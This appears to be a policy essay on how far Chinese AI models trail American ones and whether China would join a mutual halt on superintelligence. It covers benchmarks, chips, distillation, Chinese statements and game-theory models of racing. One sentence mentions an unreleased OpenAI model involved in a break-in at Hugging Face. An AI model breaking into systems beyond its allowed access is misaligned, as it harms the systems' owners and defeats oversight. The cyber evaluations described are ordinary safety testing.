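- Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, reached the level of one closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which appeared on 4 December.

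The shortest estimates of the gap came in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI". *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who spoke of a gap of "weeks". But K3's rank doesn't show how far behind it is, because that depends on how long ago an American model first did as well.

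Most of these figures suggest that the lag shrank between 2024 and the autumn of 2026. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterwards. His second figure is lower than almost any independent estimate.

The trend has not been steady, however. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026, up from three months in Epoch's October 2025 study. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months to cover, not four. The timing of releases may have distorted one of the figures,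 or the frontier may have been moving faster than usual. If the frontier is speeding up, a follower can stay four months behind while the capability gap grows.

### The difference in scores

The most dramatic claims that China has caught up come from differences in scores. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, put the gap at about 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May. It was 6% in July, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, put it at about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

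Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index had already found a gap of only 2.7% in March. Estimates from two respectable organisations therefore differed by a factor of more than three in the same spring. A percentage gap depends on which tests are included, and it does not show how long the gap would take to close.

Easy tests make the gap look small. CAISI gave the same tests to GLM-5.2 and to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview:

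| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |

Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can't measure how much stronger one is than the other. On the programming test, the American model scores nearly twice as high. An average that includes many tests like the mathematics one would make the models look almost equal.

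In a December comparison reported by EconoTimes, Kimi K3.1 Pro also trailed the top closed models, by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. China was clearly behind, but this doesn't prove that the gap widened after October, because Bloomberg Intelligence uses a different measure.

### What the tests miss

Developers choose which results to publish, and they can tune a model to well-known tests or accidentally train it on the answers. In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old, but in CAISI's tests it matched one that was eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark built by CAISI.

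CAISI is part of a government that is trying to hold back Chinese AI, so its methods are worth checking. It chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. Developers in both countries have good reason to advertise their best scores, and private tests are the best protection against this.

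A model can also do well on average and badly at something important. A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American institutes asked it to break into a simulated company network, an attack with 32 steps. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. K3 was well behind the leaders but progressing fast. It beat GLM-5.2 on both tests and completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts.

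These comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released, such as the one involved in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July. Such models matter most for recursive self-improvement, because a company can use its best system for research months before selling it. Chinese companies also have unfinished models, but they seem to have less in reserve. Z.ai, for example, had not finished training its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in late November. China's best internal models are therefore probably further behind America's than its released models are.

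### Chips and spending

The difference in training compute is much larger than the lag suggests. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, Musk's AI company, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The largest estimate for a Chinese model in the same data is 1.5 × 10²⁵, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released two months later. By these estimates, Grok 4 used about 33 times as much compute, though Epoch labels both figures speculative.

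A lead in compute doesn't produce an equally large lead in capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute and scored only about two points lower on Epoch AI's index. Developers can save compute with better algorithms, better data and help from stronger models. Epoch still calls Chinese developers' shortage of compute a huge handicap, because it makes running experiments, training bigger models and serving many users harder. The training figures also leave out most of the compute that companies use for experiments, which matter more to a developer trying to find something new.

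American companies also have far more money. The Stanford index puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. Alibaba's whole roadmap to superintelligence, one of the largest Chinese commitments, comes to just over $53 billion. The comparison is rough because private investment leaves out state funding and much of what large companies spend from their own profits.

**Licensed chips.** The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 but has since loosened the rules for some of them. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or up to 750,000 in total. By July very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. Yet Roytburg (2026)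 reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington that month. One possible explanation is that Beijing wants better chips than the H200, or wants its companies to buy Chinese chips until it can import better ones.

Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries' data centres, which doesn't require importing them. Since 19 November, a new Commerce Department rule has required licences for large amounts of this computing power. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, planned for November, until 2027. These details come from unnamed people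 familiar with the companies, who might exaggerate the harm to win sympathy or play it down to reassure investors.

Trade data suggest that smugglers took $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At roughly $31,000 each, the 2025 H100 price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, that would be nearly 100,000 chips. That many chips could supply a serious developer, but Washington was willing to license far more.

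Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese processors. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases from February. If Meituan's account is true, Chinese chips are already good enough to train a model a few months behind the frontier.

Making enough chips is harder for China because American controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of producing them at the scale frontier development needs, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also says the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, and it expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often use different software systems, so developers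 lose time adapting their models to each one.

The November restrictions could reverse some of China's recent progress. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts a possible lag of up to nine months, though Chinese companies have got around earlier controls. *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* (The Information) describes pressure from both the new rule and American AI companies, which are making it harder for Chinese developers to learn from their models.

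### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a huge number of questions and tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Otherwise the developer would have to pay experts to write worked examples, or let its model learn by trial and error, which takes much more compute. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

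OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, but distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is not itself illegal. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found Chinese developers using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Reuters points out that this could undercut the chip controls. A Chinese company that trains on an American model's answers benefits from compute it was never allowed to buy.

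On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common, but the United States objects to companies using it to copy a competitor's model without permission.

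The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic took a position close to Washington's in July and asked for tighter export controls. Anthropic loses customers to cheaper Chinese models, so it has a commercial reason to blame distillation.

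The best evidence that distillation matters is the effect of American companies' improved safeguards against it. One of the people who spoke about Z.ai's delay said these safeguards were partly responsible. Kimi K3's uneven results may be another sign. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. American companies block many hacking requests on their public models, which would leave a Chinese developer with fewer answers to copy.

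But distillation can't be the whole explanation. On 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets the model perform like models about three or four times its size. Efficient design also helps a company with few chips, whether or not it copies other models' answers. Most likely, distillation saved Chinese developers a lot of time and money, and their own engineering accounts for much of their remaining progress.

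But engineering can also involve following the leader, whose methods and results spread through published papers, employees who change jobs, and products that show what is possible. This wider process is called diffusion. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China needs more breakthroughs of its own rather than improvements to existing approaches. Yu also said that China trails in original innovation.

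### How long China would take to catch a leader that stopped

If much of China's progress comes from following the United States, China would slow down as it caught up after an American halt. Suppose China stays six months behind because both countries move at the same speed. Part of China's speed comes from having a stronger model to learn from and a proven method to imitate. If the United States stopped, China would have less left to copy each month and would have to cover more of the remaining distance with its own research and its smaller supply of chips.

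The catch-up time would then be longer than the lag. In an illustrative model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a halted leader. Scher and colleagues' estimate that an American pause might last about six months may therefore be too pessimistic, because it is close to the measured lag. Unreleased American models would lengthen the catch-up time if the companies kept them secure, because China would be further behind than public comparisons suggest.

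American policy could easily waste this advantage. China would catch up sooner if a halt left American companies with chips they no longer needed and Washington let Chinese developers buy or rent them. Researchers who lost their jobs might also move to Chinese companies. The longer estimate therefore assumes that the United States would keep its export controls, protect its models from theft and continue to limit distillation during the halt. These measures would be easier to sustain for a year than for a decade.

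If the United States stopped, China would have to move beyond the American level to reach superintelligence first, with no stronger model to learn from. Its record as a fast follower is better evidence that it could catch up than that it could take the lead. Still, China has talented researchers, and the figures give no reason to think it would never succeed.

On the evidence up to early December 2026, China has made its clearest gains in test scores, though saturated tests exaggerate them. The lag between released models has shrunk since 2024, and most estimates now put it at three to eight months, but the November restrictions may lengthen it again. China shows little sign of closing the gap in compute. Premise 2 is therefore plausible for an American halt that lasts years, but it is a weak objection to one that lasts a few months.

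## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

How quickly China could catch up matters less if it would stop when the United States did. Premise 3 of the argument from China is that it would not stop. People who state this premise can mean that China competes in AI, that China is trying to build superintelligence, or that China would refuse to stop even if the United States did.

China is clearly competing in AI. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the September 2026 White House meeting, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries might compete in AI but could cooperate even more. Such competition is reason enough to worry about a long unilateral halt, but it isn't evidence that China wants superintelligence, let alone that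 it would reject a mutual halt.

### What Beijing plans to do with AI

China's most comprehensive national AI strategy is the 2025 "AI Plus" initiative. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI applications across industries, much as the 2015 Internet Plus initiative did with the internet. Its most urgent priorities are to grow the economy and address China's demographic problems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thinks Communist Party leaders have long looked five years ahead and asked, "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals".

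The current Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". According to Transformer, this cautious wording is a sign that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach. The phrase may also be less ambitious than it sounds in English, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses. Still, the government would probably have left AGI out of the plan if it had dismissed the idea.

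China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that sees AI as something like electricity wants it in every factory and, unlike one that sees AI as a kind of nuclear weapon, has little reason to panic if a rival gets a better version a few months earlier.

Official documents can mislead, so how the Chinese government uses its resources is better evidence. Transformer reports no concerted government move to centralize control of China's compute, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. Rendall and colleagues write that neither China nor the United States has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies also let anyone download most of their best models, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it expected a small lead in AI to decide who ruled the world.

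Xi also told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control". A state that says this might avoid superintelligence, or it might still build one if it expected to stay in charge. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces China's approach to AI partly to an authoritarian state's need to keep control over a vast and changing society. Leaders with that need should fear a system that could outwit them, or a company that owned one, but they might also want such a system very much if they thought it would obey them.

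### Alibaba's roadmap

Some Chinese companies are much more open about wanting superintelligence. In February 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI the company's "primary objective", according to Fortune (2025). That month Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, or $53 billion, over three years. In September 2025 Wu told a conference in Hangzhou that AGI now seemed inevitable and would be only the beginning. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has a full translation of the speech, in which he described three stages on the way to superintelligence:

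1. **Learning from humans.** Models acquire general abilities by training on the human knowledge that the internet has collected.
2. **Assisting humans.** Models use tools, write software and carry out complex tasks. Wu thought AI had reached this stage.
3. **Surpassing humans.** Models learn from raw data about the physical world instead of human summaries of it. They also build their own training systems and improve their own designs.

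The last stage is recursive self-improvement, though Wu called it something else. He expected it to produce "super scientists" and suddenly speed up technological progress. He said Alibaba would invest more than the 380 billion yuan, and he expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. He was optimistic about how people would live alongside superintelligence and did not discuss losing control of it.

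The technology writer Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, calls Alibaba the first major Chinese technology company to seriously promote superintelligence. *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that Alibaba's new aims challenge the common view that China cares only about practical applications of AI.

The investment is weaker evidence than the speech. Alibaba is paying for cloud and AI infrastructure, which would be useful to its customers whether or not it built a superintelligence. Its own summary of the conference describes the spending and the new products but doesn't mention superintelligence (Alibaba, 2025). The sum is also modest for the industry. Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year, less than 5% of the more than $400 billion that Wu said was invested in AI globally over the previous year.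 An editor who introduced Afra's article thinks Wu is sincere, but suspects that the rise in Alibaba's share price explains more of the new message than belief does.

The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build AGI. But by spring 2026 Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of Beijing's priorities and partly because of constraints on the industry. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, lists these kinds of progress as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

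If Chinese companies economise mainly because they can't get enough chips, they might race for superintelligence once they had enough. If they are mainly following Beijing's priorities, more chips might only let them serve more customers.

Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both think AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world. They disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI, but Zhu's institute is still pursuing it.

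### What company aims show about the state

Chinese companies have good reason to avoid announcing goals that their government opposes. According to Afra, the authorities abruptly cancelled the stock market listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, after Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma, challenged the regulators in a speech in 2020. Big technology companies then stopped talking about grand visions of the future. Beijing later fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion and crippled the largest private tutoring companies with a single policy.

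Wu would therefore have been unlikely to announce a roadmap to superintelligence if he expected Beijing to object. Alibaba had made its $53 billion promise a week after Ma was seen meeting Xi (Fortune, 2025), so the company seemed to be back in favour. But Beijing could have allowed Alibaba to pursue superintelligence without ordering it to. American companies adopted the goal without any order from Washington, and Alibaba may have done the same.

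The Chinese government closed most of an industry almost overnight in the crackdown, so it could probably also make a handful of AI companies stop. In the United States, this would take an act of Congress or a president willing to stretch his powers. Whether China would accept a mutual halt therefore depends much more on Xi than on Wu.

### The most dangerous fiction

The Chinese government seems to have shown little interest in superintelligence, yet many Americans believe it is racing to build one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, tries to explain why in his 2026 chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He accepts that China competes in AI but disputes the story that it is racing to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. He calls that story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. A passage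 in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) also argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors followed the story's history in *When the Chips Are Down*, a study from April 2026 that describes technology companies as power brokers. Transformer, whose editor was one of the co-authors, published many of the findings:

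- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. He was there to answer for Facebook's handling of its users' data.
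- In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

Officials have also used the race to justify opposite policies. Senior members of the Biden administration thought AGI might be near, so they restricted China's supply of chips. Several of Trump's advisers thought AGI was not near and wanted to win by selling American technology as widely as possible, including chips to China. The idea of a race outlasted the change of administration because either policy could be described as "beating China".

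Transformer has a stake in the debate too. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, a foundation then called Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the research groups that influenced Biden's policy. The history explains why Americans might believe in a race that did not exist, but it can't show that none exists now. Beijing's plans and funding are better evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

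He calls the fiction dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling. If American leaders say they are racing for permanent dominance, Chinese leaders have to consider that the Americans may mean it, and building a superintelligence starts to look like self-defence. In the summer of 2025, during an AI conference in Shanghai, the White House published a plan that opened by declaring that the United States was racing for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

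Others have reached similar conclusions. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of essays from a Cambridge University project. The contributors worry less about whether there really is an arms race than about the idea becoming self-fulfilling. Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects that American pressure will lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan.

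Eight years of American talk about a race to AGI may already have helped persuade some Chinese founders to join it. Afra finds that Wu's speech borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley and that Chinese founders study American companies closely.

### Intentions can change

The usual reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what it intends. Even Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence "at any rate in public". A secret project would produce no public speeches or planning documents. It would need many chips, but China already has large commercial data centres, and the government could divert some of them to the project before foreign spies noticed.

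China's current intentions are also a poor guide to what Beijing would want once superintelligence looked near. China's leaders wrote AI Plus for roughly the AI that existed in 2025. If they became convinced that an American company was months away from a system that could disarm them, they would be unlikely to keep treating AI mainly as a way to help factories. The warning in the Party journal *Qiushi* about an intelligence explosion suggests that at least some people in the Party have begun to take the possibility seriously.

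This is a good reason not to rely on China's present lack of interest, but a poor reason to assume that China is racing, because it would apply whatever China did. If public plans to build a superintelligence would show that China was racing, the absence of such plans is at least some evidence that it isn't.

If China's leaders changed their minds and came to believe in superintelligence, they might either race or negotiate, depending partly on what the United States was doing. They would learn at the same time that they could lose control of it, and the *Qiushi* article focused on the danger to human survival rather than on the benefits. If their intentions are hidden and can change, the natural response is an agreement that doesn't depend on trusting them.

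### How China has received the slowdown proposals

Most published Chinese reactions to the American proposals express suspicion. In a *Global Times* article of September 2026, Chinese experts accused both sides of the American debate of wanting to contain China, and gave their reasons in some detail. Sputnik reprinted the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought the talk of slowing down was meant to pressure China and keep competitors from narrowing the gap. He didn't expect any company to slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a story that investors tell to protect their interests. He said they also give American companies a face-saving excuse, because their enormous spending has not bought them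 an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, blamed a habit of zero-sum thinking. He said Americans always assume that other countries would do to them what they would do to others.

The article ends with a response from Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, who said that all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder good global governance.

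The experts have a point about American primacy. In a September essay, Amodei asked companies to slow down, and he also asked Washington to tighten chip export controls and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. American companies would slow by no more than their lead, while the government worked to extend it. Amodei has reasons for this that have nothing to do with hegemony, but a Chinese official who read the essay would see a plan in which the United States stays ahead throughout.

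Fudan University's analysis of Anthropic's June proposal is more measured. It recognises that a pause would work only if both the United States and China took part, and argues that developers could train models secretly in private data centres, that AI would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated, and that start-ups and universities would fall outside any agreement. It points out that in May 2026 eight American companies agreed to supply AI for the military's classified networks, which outsiders would find even harder to check. It also notes that Anthropic released two new models five days after calling for a pause.

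Analysts cited by Fudan say a pause would make it harder for new competitors to enter, and so prolong Anthropic's advantage. Many of the critics Fudan cites are Western, including Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who both think Anthropic exaggerates how close AI is to improving itself. Some of China's scepticism is therefore much the same as America's.

None of these reactions is a refusal. The experts in the *Global Times* object to a slowdown that would favour the United States, and Ma Jihua fears that the Americans would cheat, just as Americans fear that China would. These experts are academics and analysts, and may not know what Xi thinks. Before the September meeting, the commentator Rapley (2026) guessed in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Xi might answer a request to slow down by telling Trump to deal with his own AI if it worried him. Trump claimed that China,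 like him, wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In the Chinese account, Xi offered to keep talking and to work together to prevent misuse, but did not offer to halt.

### The terms China would probably want

Beijing doesn't seem to have stated publicly what it would want in exchange for a halt, but its policies and complaints suggest several conditions.

China's most important condition for a halt would probably be that it not lock in the American lead. If both countries stopped on the same day, China would remain months behind for as long as the agreement lasted. A common limit on capability would suit China better. If the limit were set at the level of the best American models on the day of signing, American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could continue until they caught up. The United States would lose its lead but would not fall behind, so the deal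 might meet Trump's condition that guardrails must not leave the country far behind China. Many in Washington would still see it as too generous to China.

China would also want chips. Xi had already asked for looser export controls in September, and he would be unlikely to sign an agreement that left them all in place. The United States would find this demand hard to meet, because more chips would let China return to the frontier faster if the agreement collapsed. The two countries might settle on chips that China could use only to run existing AI, in data centres open to inspection.

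A third condition, that China could go on applying AI throughout its economy, would require the United States to give up little. A halt on more capable systems would barely affect AI Plus. It might even help Chinese companies, because customers would have more reason to choose by price if the best models stopped improving. China is already "competing aggressively on cost, openness and distribution", according to a JPMorgan analysis quoted in the *Global Times*. China might therefore have less to lose from a halt than the United States, whose companies have bet far more on building the most capable models.

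Finally, China would want to help write the rules. In July 2026 it formed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, to promote AI governance, according to The Irish Times' *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (2026). Irish Examiner's *Chinese president calls for global governance effort over AI* (2026) reports that Xi called for a global effort to govern AI that same week. Many developing countries hope AI will let them skip stages of technological development, according to The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026). China would probably ask for a treaty that protected their access to AI.

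The US government may find this condition the hardest to accept. Two days before he received Xi, Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. He did not rule out a deal with China alone, but his refusal was plainer than anything Xi or his spokesman said that month.

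## When it pays a state to race and when to stop

Premise 5 of the argument from China is that coming second to China would be worse than the dangers of racing. Whether this is true for the United States depends partly on what China does. An American race would create a danger that nobody would otherwise face if China had stopped, but if China were racing anyway, American racing might add little danger and would improve the odds of winning. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these cases separately. Its models leave out most of politics, but they show what a government has to believe for racing to be its best choice.

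### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

Game theorists call an outcome stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing is the only stable outcome, even though both sides would prefer that neither raced.

In a trust dilemma, each side does best by matching the other, so mutual stopping and mutual racing are both stable. The textbook example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the other to leave does better to catch a rabbit alone.

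In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by cheating even if it were sure the other was complying, so a treaty needs penalties. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat once it is sure the other is complying, so a treaty mainly needs to provide that assurance. People who say the United States can't stop usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman are among those who see a trust dilemma. Which description is right depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with losing the race.

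### Why racers cut corners

The best-known model of the race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), is about safety rather than stopping. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

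A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is large, a team gains little by cutting corners, and the race is safer.

The formulas in the paper give the chance of disaster when each team plays its best strategy. For μ = 2, they work out as follows:

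| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer and, in this example, more teams make it more dangerous. More surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities also makes it more dangerous. A team that knows no team's capability, not even its own, can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only make its own AI more likely to fail. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too.

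When every team knows where the others stand, a close second can see that cutting safety a little would put it in front. The leader then has to cut its own safety until the second team no longer gains by doing the same. At maximum enmity, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a leader ahead by 0.1 runs a 90% risk of disaster.

Two of this model's assumptions limit how well it applies to superintelligence. The competitor with the best score always wins, although research also depends on luck. And e never exceeds 1, so a disaster is never worse than losing, which excludes anyone who fears extinction more than defeat.

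*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. In its model, a state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on a number m, called decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 73% of the time when m = 2 and 99% of the time when m = 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

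Whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's progress also depends on how decisive the race is. They may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and rush. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is riskier than secrecy only when the race is very decisive, above about m = 6 in the case they plot. If recursive self-improvement turned small leads into large ones, it would make the race more decisive, so publishing exact comparisons of American and Chinese models may be safer now than during an intelligence explosion.

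They illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He may have hoped that the Americans would give up, but they believed that they were behind and hurried to build more missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A false belief that China is racing to superintelligence could have the same effect. Their example of open knowledge making a close race worse is the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. That race endangered few people outside the two space programmes, so it shows states hurrying but not risking a catastrophe.

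The atomic bomb is a better example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and they put money into the work and kept it secret. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, and the United States went ahead with the first test although some of them were still worried.

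### When catastrophe is worse than losing

Roussel and colleagues let a catastrophe be far worse than defeat. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so it may still reach superintelligence first, but it goes more slowly. Four quantities determine what each state should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the front-runner is ahead of the laggard.
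- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, falls on both states, whoever caused it. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. More uncertainty makes the result depend less on who is ahead or who hurries.

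Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. They base this on surveys of researchers, whose typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5%, though researchers in an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. They also assume that a state that pauses never causes a catastrophe, which is optimistic, since nobody knows that full precautions would work.

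Depending on the four quantities, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

- In **Safe Harmony**, both states do best to pause.
- In **Trust**, both prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In **Preemption**, mutual racing is the only stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In **Subversion**, the front-runner pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

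A simplified version of the model shows where the boundaries come from. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and a state that races alone wins 90% of the time. A lone racer then wins safely with a probability of 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 and causes a catastrophe with a probability of 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. Working out the other cases in the same way gives one state's average payoff:

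| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state pauses** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| **The state races** | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If its rival pauses, a state does better by racing as long as C is below about 1.96. If its rival races, it does better by racing until C reaches about 21.7. Below 1.96, then, racing is best whatever the rival does, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 21.7, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Between the two values, each state does best by matching the other, so they face a trust dilemma.

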